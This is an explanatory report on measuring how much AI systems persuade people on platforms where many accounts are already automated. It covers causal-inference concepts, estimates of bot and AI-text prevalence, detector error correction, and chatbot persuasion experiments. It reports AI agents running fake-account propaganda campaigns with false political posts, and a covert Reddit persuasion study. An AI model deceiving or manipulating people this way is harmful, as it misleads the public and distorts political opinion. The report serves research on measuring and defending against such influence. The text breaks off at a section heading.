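# Measuring AI Persuasion on Platforms Where Many Accounts Are Already Automated

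## What does an influence evaluation measure, and what must be true for it to work?

An influence evaluation estimates how much an AI system changes what people believe or do. Many run inside a paid survey, where some participants talk with a chatbot about a political question, others talk about something neutral, and everyone answers the same questions afterwards. Others run on a live platform, such as a forum or a social network, where AI accounts post among ordinary users. The live setting is closer to what worries people about AI persuasion, but it is harder to learn from because users talk to one another and bots were there before the study began. On Reddit, for example, bots announce rules, moderate threads and post jokes, and some pose as people and provoke arguments (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026).

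In this report, *evaluated agents* are the AI accounts or chatbots whose influence a study sets out to measure. *Background bots* are all other automated accounts on the platform, which the study does not control.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 active users. A research team picks 500 of them at random, and for a month its AI accounts reply to their posts about city traffic, arguing for a congestion charge. The other 500 get no such replies. The team then asks all 1,000 how strongly they support the charge, on a scale from 0 to 100. The treated users average 58 and the control users 55, so the team reports that its AI accounts raised support by three points.

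This is an ordinary A/B test, like one in which a platform shows a random subset of users a new feed ranking and compares them with users who kept the old one. Large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Statistics*). The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to say what caused the three-point effect and which people it applies to.

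### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The usual way to make that question exact comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, who developed it for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin, who extended it to studies without random assignment in 1974. Imbens and Rubin's *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* gives the textbook version. Each user $i$ has two *potential outcomes*: $Y_i(1)$, the support that user would express after a month of AI replies, and $Y_i(0)$, the support the same user would express at the same moment without them. The effect on that user is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody can observe because each user either got the replies or did not. Asking people before and after the month doesn't solve this problem. Imbens and Rubin count the same person at a later date as a different unit, and a fuel price rise during the month could have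 changed opinion without any AI influence.

Here are four invented users, with both columns filled in as only an all-knowing observer could fill them.

| User | Support without AI replies, $Y_i(0)$ | Support with AI replies, $Y_i(1)$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Carla | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Dev | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Average | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The team sees one number per row and estimates the average effect by the *difference in means*, the average outcome of the treated group minus that of the control group. If it happens to treat Ana and Ben, it gets 48 − 65 = −17. If it treats Carla and Dev, it gets 68 − 45 = +23. Both are badly wrong. But there are six ways to choose two users out of four, and the six differences (−17, −5, 2, 4, 11 and 23) average exactly 3. Random assignment guarantees this, because every user has the same chance of landing in either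 group:

$$E\left[\bar Y_{\text{treated}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

With 1,000 users the swings around the true value become small, and statisticians know how to put a margin of error on them.

However, the table assumes that Carla has a single number for "without AI replies", regardless of what happened to Ana, Ben and Dev, and a single number for "with AI replies", regardless of what those replies contained.

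### SUTVA, and how a platform breaks it

That assumption is called the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. The name dates from Rubin (1980), in *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data*. The assumption has two parts, no interference between units and no varying versions of a treatment. Rubin credits the first to David Cox's 1958 book on experiments and the second to a 1935 paper by Neyman, in a passage quoted in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025).

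*Interference* means that one unit's outcome depends on the treatment given to another unit. Imbens and Rubin give an example from farming, where researchers guarded against it by leaving unfertilized strips between plots so that fertilizer would not leach from one to the next. Nothing similar separates users on the congestion-charge forum, where an AI reply to Ben sits in a public thread that Carla, a control user, can read. Even if she never sees it, Ben may repeat its best argument to her a week later. Either way the treatment has a *spillover*, an effect on someone the team did not assign to it, and the control average no longer measures what support would have been without the AI accounts. Cinelli and colleagues say that in social science spillovers "are often the rule, rather than the exception". Some treatments spill over less than others. In Oda and colleagues' study, research accounts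 gave Reddit users small awards, and everyone could see the badge, but only the recipient could see who had sent it and why.

If we drop this half of the assumption, each user has a separate potential outcome for every possible pattern of treatment across the forum. With 1,000 users, that is $2^{1000}$ potential outcomes per user, compared with two under SUTVA, and the experiment reveals only one of them. We therefore still need some restriction on how users affect one another. Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, describes the options, which range from each person responding only to their own treatment to anyone being able to affect anyone. The useful cases lie between these extremes. For example, people might respond only to what happens within a reference group, or only to how many others received the treatment, regardless of who they were.

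A rule of this kind is an *exposure mapping*. It reduces everyone's assignments to the few features that the researcher assumes matter for one person. Aronow and colleagues give a mapping with four values. On the forum, these would be that the AI replied to you but none of your contacts, to at least one of your contacts but not you, to you and at least one contact, or to none of you. If the mapping is right, each user has four potential outcomes instead of one for every possible combination of assignments across the forum. If it is wrong, the experiment's data may not show it.

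The second half of SUTVA says that a treatment has no hidden versions that lead to different outcomes. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two tablets labelled "aspirin", one fresh and one too old to work properly. AI replies vary far more. The model writes a new text each time, some users get an answer within a minute while others get one after people have stopped posting in the thread, and some users spot the bot while others take it for a person. Imbens and Rubin suggest redefining the treatment as a random draw from the available versions. This is usually sensible on a platform, but the result then applies only to that mixture of replies, and the mixture changes if the developer updates the model halfway through the month.

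The control condition also has versions, because of background bots. Among control users, who get no replies from the evaluated agents, some get no replies at all, while others end up arguing with somebody else's bot about the same congestion charge. This variety doesn't violate SUTVA by itself, since Imbens and Rubin require only that each unit have a well-defined outcome under each treatment, not that conditions be alike across units. The violation occurs if how much the bots engage with one user depends on another user's assignment. For example, bots that seek out busy threads would follow the evaluated agents into treated users' discussions, leaving control users' threads quieter than they would otherwise have been.

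Some statisticians think the field worries too much about this. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays Spiegelman's conference talk arguing that SUTVA is mostly unnecessary for valid causal inference. Gelman agrees that serious applied work now models spillovers directly. (The post states the second half of SUTVA as "deterministic potential outcomes", meaning that chance plays no part in a person's response. Rubin's condition is different, and Imbens and Rubin explicitly allow chance.) Gelman also calls untangling spillovers an ill-posed problem, one that the data alone don't settle, and would solve it with reasonable prior assumptions. That seems right where researchers know roughly who affects whom, as with an infection in a household. On a platform with an opaque ranking algorithm and an unknown number of bots, the answer would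 depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Three questions about the same agents

Even a perfect experiment must specify the exact quantity it is trying to estimate, which statisticians call its *estimand*. On a platform with background bots, there are at least three candidates. The notation $Y(a,b)$ stands for the average outcome among human users when the evaluated agents operate at level $a$ and the background bots at level $b$. The evaluated agents are absent when $a = 0$ and run as planned when $a = 1$. For background bots, $b$ on its own means today's level and $b = 0$ means none.

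- The *added effect*, $Y(1,b) - Y(0,b)$, is what changes when the evaluated agents join the platform as it stands.
- The *effect on a bot-free platform*, $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, is what the same agents would do if they were the only automated accounts there.
- The *effect of all automation together*, $Y(1,b) - Y(0,0)$, compares the platform with every automated account on it to the same platform with none.

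The level $b$ refers to which bots run and how their owners have programmed them. If those bots react to the evaluated agents, by arguing back or upvoting them, the reaction is an effect of adding the agents and belongs in $Y(1,b)$.

A line of algebra connects the first quantity with the third:

$$Y(1,b) - Y(0,0) = \left[Y(1,b) - Y(0,b)\right] + \left[Y(0,b) - Y(0,0)\right]$$

The second bracket is the influence of the background bots alone. A study that varies only the evaluated agents gives no information about this influence, so it could find a small added effect even if automation as a whole has a very large one.

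The added effect equals the bot-free effect only if background bots leave the agents' influence unchanged. They could plausibly reduce it, because users who have already heard the case for a congestion charge from twenty bots may learn little from one more, or may have stopped trusting strangers online. They could also increase it by reposting and upvoting whatever is popular, which could spread the agents' arguments to far more people.

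The team on the congestion-charge forum ran its study with background bots present for both treated and control users. Leaving interference aside, its three-point result is therefore a valid estimate of an added effect. It would be wrong to report three points as the AI's persuasive power in general, because that is a claim about $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$.

### Treating one person and treating everyone

With interference, each of these questions has two versions, depending on how many people the agents reach. The *direct effect* is the change in a person's outcome when only that person is treated. The *global effect* is the average outcome if everyone were treated minus the average if no one were. Under SUTVA, the average direct effect equals the global effect, so ordinary A/B tests can ignore the distinction.

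The vocabulary comes largely from vaccine research, where one person's protection depends on everybody else's. In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined a set of effects for trials that first assign each group a share to vaccinate and then pick individuals within it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) restates these effects in notation that is easy to apply here. Let $\bar Y(w;s)$ be the average outcome of people whose own treatment is $w$ when a share $s$ of the population is treated. Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect, $\bar Y(1;s) - \bar Y(0;s)$, compares treated with untreated people at any given share $s$. The direct effect defined above is the special case in which the share is practically zero, $\bar Y(1;0) - \bar Y(0;0)$. The global effect is $\bar Y(1;1) - \bar Y(0;0)$.

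The forum study treated half the users, so its difference in means estimates neither of those two. It estimates $\bar Y(1;\tfrac12) - \bar Y(0;\tfrac12)$. Aronow and colleagues show that a quantity of this sort stays well defined when SUTVA fails, as an average over all the assignments that the design could have produced. But it is tied to the design, and a team that treated a tenth of the forum would be estimating something else. The distance to the global effect has two parts:

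$$\bar Y(1;1) - \bar Y(0;0) = \left[\bar Y(1;\tfrac12) - \bar Y(0;\tfrac12)\right] + \left[\bar Y(1;1) - \bar Y(1;\tfrac12)\right] + \left[\bar Y(0;\tfrac12) - \bar Y(0;0)\right]$$

The first bracket on the right is what the team measured. The second is how much further treated users would change if the AI accounts also replied to the other half of the forum. The third is what control users have already picked up from treated users, which the team's subtraction removed from the result.

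The direct effect of AI persuasion may be larger than its global effect, even if persuaded people persuade others. Epidemiologists used the direct effect of COVID-19 vaccines, the deaths prevented among vaccinated people, as a lower bound on deaths prevented overall. Jia and colleagues tested this bound in a simulated epidemic. It held when vaccine efficacy, transmission and fatality stayed constant over time. When efficacy waned, it failed for the deaths that further vaccination could have prevented. When transmission or fatality rose over time, it failed both for those deaths and for the deaths already prevented. The bound could fail for persuasion too. People may read a forum post from one AI account with interest but stop reading replies if AI accounts answer every post, which could make the global effect smaller than the direct one.

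### Which number a decision needs

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much effect it would add at the scale of the release, with the background bots still active. If the agents will reach a fifth of users, then $a = 1$ should mean reaching a fifth of users, and the average should include people who never get a reply. A direct effect measured in a small trial can inform this decision only when combined with an argument about spillovers. The background can also change between the test and the release, so a result measured at one level of $b$ may no longer apply.

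For a platform deciding on removals, the right comparison depends on which accounts it would remove. If it would take down only the evaluated agents, the relevant quantity is again the added effect. If it would remove all automation, the quantity is $Y(1,b) - Y(0,0)$, and if it would spare the evaluated agents (because they have labels or a licence, for example), it is $Y(1,b) - Y(1,0)$. Jia and colleagues draw a parallel distinction between deaths that vaccination has averted, which compares the present with a lower level of vaccination, and deaths that it could still avert, which compares the present with a higher one. Similarly, removing agents compares the present with a lower level of automation and releasing them compares it with a higher one, and the two effects need not be equal and opposite. The team also has to specify whether $Y(0,0)$ describes a platform that never had bots or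 one that deleted them last week, because people who changed their minds last year will not change them back when an account disappears.

Persuasion researchers mostly want to know how well the system persuades attentive people when nothing else is influencing them. That is a direct effect on a bot-free platform. A survey experiment with a chatbot comes reasonably close to measuring it, though participants arrive with opinions they formed on platforms full of bots.

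### Attitudes, behaviour and engagement

These definitions do not specify the outcome $Y$. Studies of AI influence use three kinds of outcome. *Attitudes* are what people say they think, usually on a survey scale. *Behaviour* is what they do at some personal sacrifice or risk, such as giving money or signing a petition under their own name. *Engagement* is their activity on the platform, which consists of posts, votes and replies. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental habits, concludes from earlier work that the effects of conversational AI on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

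*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the gap between attitudes and behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots urged people to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, a standard calculation puts the 95% intervals at roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8. The ranking of strategies is stronger evidence of the gap, because packing the conversation with facts about the issue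 moved attitudes most and signing least. Attitude change was also concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, while extra signing was concentrated among those who already did.

Effects on attitudes do sometimes extend to behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI model with human canvassers at raising donations and found that the advantage AI had shown on attitudes carried over to giving. An attitude measure could be a fair guide to whether AI persuades better than people but a poor guide to which prompt works best. The forum team therefore can't infer much about how many users would write to the council from a three-point shift in support for a congestion charge.

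Engagement is the easiest outcome to collect on a platform and the furthest from persuasion. In a Reddit experiment, Oda and colleagues randomly assigned 2,442 contributions to receive either no award or one of eight kinds of award. The awards came from an apparently human account or an obvious bot, and each gave one of four reasons. Many recipients sent a private thank-you, more often to the apparently human account than to the bot. Yet no kind of award made people post more than the control group over the next 12 hours, and people who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery posted less (p = 0.027 for the number of contributions, 0.009 for their total length). The team did not correct for multiple comparisons, and neither result would survive a correction for even the eight comparisons with the control group, so the drop may be due to chance. The thank-you messages and post counts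 lead to different conclusions about whether the awards influenced anyone, and neither measures whether anyone changed their mind. Counts of votes and replies also include activity by background bots, while $Y(a,b)$ is an average over people.

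## How much of a platform is automated, and how well can anyone tell?

The added effect of a group of AI accounts depends on $b$, the level of background bots on the platform they join. Estimating $b$ means estimating the platform's *saturation*, the share of its accounts, posts or exposures that are automated. An exposure is one person seeing one post. These three shares can differ widely on a single platform, and they are easy to confuse with the share of web traffic that comes from machines.

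Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 accounts (5%) on the congestion-charge forum are background bots. Bots post more often than people, so they write 20% of the posts. The ranking algorithm places most of those low, so only 8% of the posts that people see come from bots. Search engines and AI companies also constantly copy the forum's pages, so 60% of the requests reaching its server come from software that never posts. A team would use the 8% to assess the risk of bots influencing its control users and the 5% to estimate how many of its subjects might be bots, but it wouldn't need the 60% for either.

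Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 61.9% of the requests counted in late August 2026 by Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. That figure includes requests from programs that fetch pages to index them, and an account that posts propaganda twice a day adds almost nothing to it.

### AI-written text and automated accounts

People also often confuse who wrote a text with who operates the account that posted it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a LinkedIn post publishes AI-written text from a human account, while a bot that only reposts what people write publishes human text from an automated account. In 2026 OpenAI described an influence campaign that had used its models to promote the website of a supposed expert community. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some of them years old. A detector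 of AI-written text should not flag an old article written by a person.

An influence study needs to distinguish AI-written text from automated accounts, because a person who drafts replies with a chatbot still has opinions the study can measure, and a bot does not. Most of the recent figures are about text, and the best figures on accounts are older.

### How many accounts are bots?

*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) examined about 200 million Twitter accounts that posted about seven events or topics between 2018 and 2021, including the 2020 US election, the coronavirus pandemic and two Marvel films. It used a classifier called BotHunter to score each account, with a cut-off of 0.70 to separate bots from people. On average, BotHunter classed about 20% of the accounts as bots, with a peak of 43% for the US election. It also classed about 20% of users as bots in data from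 2023 to 2025.

The denominator here is accounts that posted about a particular event. Ng and Carley note that their result agrees with Elon Musk's 2022 claim that at least 20% of Twitter users were bots, but Musk was talking about all users, so the agreement means little. They also write that 20% of the "chatter" comes from bots, but they found that bots tweet more than people, so bots' share of posts was presumably higher. Bots made up only 7.3% of the accounts with which an average human user exchanged replies, mentions, quotes or retweets.

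Higher figures often reflect an unusual sample or a different cut-off. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classed 47% of the Twitter accounts it studied (44,121 of 93,499) as bots, by combining the public tool Botometer with the research team's own models. The team calls any single cut-off a simplification and repeated its analyses at several others. The 47% figure comes from one set of political conversations and one cut-off, so it can't be generalized to Twitter as a whole.

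### How much of the text is AI-written?

The best recent data on what people see comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection. Its browser extension checks posts as users scroll past them. According to PPC Land, Pangram analyzed 1,002,627 posts from users who agreed to share their data, counted each post once and left out anything under 50 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

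| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

These figures come closer to measuring exposure than a random sample of posts would, since somebody saw every post. They are still not exposure shares, because a post that one user scrolled past counts as much as one that thousands saw. The users are also unusual because they chose to install an AI detector. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text, which would make the figures a lower bound. That is plausible, but some people may have installed the extension because their feeds were already full of AI text, which would bias the figures upward.

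Saturation also varies within a platform. The Decoder reports that 98% of replies on Reddit tested as human-written, and the agents evaluated on the congestion-charge forum would be posting replies. Two academic studies of Reddit suggest the same, although neither estimates the overall share of AI text.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for AI-written text in 51 large subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) from 2022 to 2024. They excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. They counted a text as AI-written only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of 99% or more. They describe AI text as marginal overall, with monthly peaks of 8.5% of comments in r/teenagers and 1.3% in r/politics. The 99% threshold misses a lot of AI text, so these are low estimates for the longer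 comments, and they don't cover the short ones.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used the same detector but did not label individual posts. It compared average scores before ChatGPT's launch with average scores from January 2024 to November 2025, in 26 advice communities and 90 hobby communities. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities, but comments showed no such difference. This method cancels any constant bias in the detector, but it also cancels any rise in AI text that both kinds of community shared. If AI wrote 10% more of the comments everywhere on Reddit, the comparison would still show no difference.

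Some of the higher figures in circulation are misquotations. In *Should You Use AI To Write LinkedIn Posts?*, Mousicos (2026) writes of Pangram's results that "nearly half of all LinkedIn posts are written by AI", although the article's first sentence correctly limits this to long posts. Mind Matters ran the headline "Over half of LinkedIn posts now AI-generated" above a text about "longer posts". Pangram's figure for shorter LinkedIn posts was 30%, and it did not count posts under 50 words. None of these percentages measures the share of bots, since Pangram attributes much of LinkedIn's AI text to professionals posting under their own names.

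### Correcting for detector error

All these figures come from detectors that make mistakes. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written posts that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of human-written posts that it correctly leaves alone, so one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. The flagged share combines correct and false flags:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

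Solving for the true share gives the correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 150 of 1,000 forum posts, or 15%, and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of AI-written posts is then 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%, and about 107 of the flagged posts are AI-written and 43 are by people. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the estimate falls by nearly half, to 0.05/0.70, or 7.1%, and about 93 of the 150 flagged posts are by people.

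Specificity matters even more when saturation is low. Suppose Pangram flagged as AI-written the 2% of Reddit replies that did not test as human-written. With a specificity of 0.98, human writing alone would produce that many flags, and the true share could be zero. If the false-positive rate is instead about one in 10,000, as Spero says, nearly all of the flagged replies are AI-written. Columbia Journalism Review cites a University of Chicago study that also supports a very low rate. It found essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages, though that is weaker evidence about short Reddit replies.

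### Measuring the errors on old pages

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. A vendor's rates may not hold for a different kind of text, and researchers rarely have a large set of current posts whose authorship they know. One solution is to run the detector on text written before language models were widely used, where almost every flag must be a false positive.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI text across the web as a whole. The team used an open version of Pangram's detector to score 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and also ran a second detector on the English and bilingual pages. They had set the open Pangram detector to wrongly flag 1% of human text in standard test sets. In the 30 snapshots from before 2022, however, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of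 English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them. Assuming a 1% error rate would have led the team to badly overestimate AI text on bilingual pages.

Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This supports treating the open version's flags as errors. The result is also consistent with Spero's figure of one in 10,000, although the check used web pages and a later model than the one behind the browsing data.

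Old pages can't be used to measure sensitivity, because they contain no AI text to miss, so the team used collections of text with known authorship. The open detector caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages. The team then combined sensitivity and specificity in a statistical model. Both could vary with language, and specificity could also vary with page length, type of site and how central the site is in the web's network of links. The team estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

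The interval covers only the uncertainty in the model. Much of the labelled AI text came from 2023 systems, and if newer systems are harder to detect, the true share is higher than the estimate. The two detectors also tend to miss the same texts, which the team says lowers its estimate.

The estimated share varied widely around the average. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. It was 11.6% among the most central sites, which are mostly web platforms and infrastructure such as WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the least central. If people spend most of their time on well-known sites, they probably see less AI text than a count of pages suggests.

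The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. Fortune reports that Pew found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pew used English-language pages and did not correct for detector error. Their own English-only estimate a month later was more than three times as high. Missed AI text could explain the whole gap only if Pew's detector caught less than a third of it, so the definitions probably differ too, with Visokay and colleagues also counting pages that AI only edited. Pew also found evidence of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The AI share is higher among new pages than among all pages because old human-written pages stay online. The same would be true of a forum with a long archive.

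Researchers can apply the same method to any platform with a public archive that goes back to 2021, and Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison on Reddit is a version of it. The method assumes that human writing would have triggered the detector equally often in both periods, which may not be true if different people now write there. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports, for example, that an early OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from users who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of posts from a general sample. A community with more writers whom a detector often mistakes for AI will appear to contain more AI text.

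### Detecting accounts that run on language models

Detectors do much better on accounts than on single posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter posts that includes posts from accounts run by language models. They report each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher score than a randomly chosen human post. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

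On single posts, the existing methods scored between 0.54 and 0.62, and the team's best new classifier scored 0.72. Averaging the scores of all posts from each account raised the existing methods to between 0.67 and 0.86 and the best new classifier to 0.99. Twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Fast-DetectGPT, the detector used in both Reddit studies, scored only 0.54 on single posts, but these were tweets, which are shorter than the texts those studies selected.

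The AUC of 0.99 is probably too optimistic for 2026. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that Fox8-23 predates today's models and contains only bots that had revealed themselves, which made them relatively easy to spot. An AUC also can't be used in the correction formula, which requires the sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off.

Older tools that look for bot-like accounts have a similar problem. Ng and Carley had three small language models write 20 tweets each and scored them with BotHunter. The average score was 0.69, just below their cut-off of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15. BotHunter would therefore have missed a large share of these tweets, so the number of accounts that run on language models could be growing even though the 20% figure is stable.

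*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) pools detections across users, time windows and topics, not just within single accounts. When Grimme inserted artificial campaigns into real message streams, the method recovered clear patterns from them. It also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election, though nobody knows the true amounts.

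### What platforms catch

Platforms see login records and payment data that outsiders do not, but press coverage of their counts can still leave even the trend unclear. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit's systems catch roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and revoke close to two million inauthentic votes. They also block up to 23 million "spam views" a day, which PPC Land explains as views of spam that real users would otherwise have had. Engadget gives a 20% fall in spam exposure for January to March 2026 compared with the previous three months, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, calls it a year-over-year fall.

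These numbers count only what Reddit caught, so none of them measures prevalence. Another two million inauthentic votes a day stay in the totals if Reddit catches half of them, or eight million if it catches a fifth.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement on other platforms to test how much of it they catch. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, from September to November 2025. For €252, the team bought comments, likes, shares and views for 126 of its own non-political posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 100,000 units of engagement. The team knew that all of it was fake, so the share that disappeared from each platform is a rough measure of that platform's sensitivity in detecting cheap, commercially sold manipulation.

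| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average the platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Deleting an account often left its likes and comments in place, though. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts but left most of the engagement, and Bluesky removed more than half but left all of it. A study that counts likes could include likes from bots that have since been deleted. The test did not cover Reddit or measure how many real users each platform removes by mistake, so its results can't be used to estimate prevalence from Reddit's daily counts.

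### Campaigns run by AI agents in 2026

In March 2026, USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) described a demonstration in which a team of AI agents received a goal, wrote its own posts, copied whatever worked for teammates and amplified their messages. Reports of such campaigns on real platforms followed six months later. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, cite US officials and security researchers who said that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of agents built on Chinese open models. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude.

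One of the groups, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, said it bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye's co-founder said the project was defensive research and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement had not been very successful.

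Such campaigns may not have raised the number of bots much. Two Six Technologies, which tracks foreign influence, counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for each of Russia and China throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase. The accounts' post volume halved, and the company thinks the operators are probably using AI to improve quality instead. It can only count accounts it has identified, so it could be missing well-disguised ones. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) expects AI to raise both the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but considers the campaigns' effect on public opinion an open question.

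A thousand working accounts are too few to noticeably change the saturation of a platform like X. If the same thousand joined the congestion-charge forum, they would make up half of its accounts.

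## What have experiments on AI persuasion found, and what did they assume?

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from surveys in which paid participants talk with one chatbot. These surveys find large effects. A few field experiments have tested AI systems, or simpler bots, on people who were using an app or a platform for their own purposes, and most found small effects. The exception is a covert experiment on Reddit that reported high success rates but had no control group.

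### One person and one chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved it by 15.9 points.

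Some participants only read a 200-word message from the AI. Talking with the AI was more persuasive than reading its message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that reading alone moved opinion by about seven points. The effect of reading may be the better estimate of persuasion on a platform, where most people who read a post don't argue with its author. Tailoring the arguments to each participant added only 0.43 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

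*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with people using a similar set-up, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants who did not know which they were talking to. Relative to a neutral chat, AI moved attitudes by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary crowd workers by 4.7. In the donation experiment, where participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

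The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the team limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

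### Why surveys avoid interference

Each participant in these experiments talks in a private window and answers the final questions within minutes. Participants live all over the country, so few of them know one another, and anyone who repeats the chatbot's argument to another participant will usually do so after both have finished the survey. The researchers also decide what the control group sees. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants chatted about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, and no background bot could join the conversation.

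In the comparison with human experts, participants could still have affected the results in two small ways through interference. Participants averaged 2.7 conversations each, so earlier conversations could have affected their responses to later ones. The team adjusted for the number of previous conversations and found that AI's advantage also held in people's first session. Debaters and canvassers who were talking to one participant were also unavailable to others, so participants assigned to a human got a partner less often than those assigned to AI. The team found that this did not change AI's advantage.

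These surveys also differed from a forum, where an AI reply appears among other replies and people can scroll past it. The researchers chose the topic, nothing else was on the screen, and participants had to stay for at least two turns. Most stayed longer than they had to, so the conversations were not merely a chore. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey, and call this a critical bottleneck for persuasion in practice.

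### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues quietly

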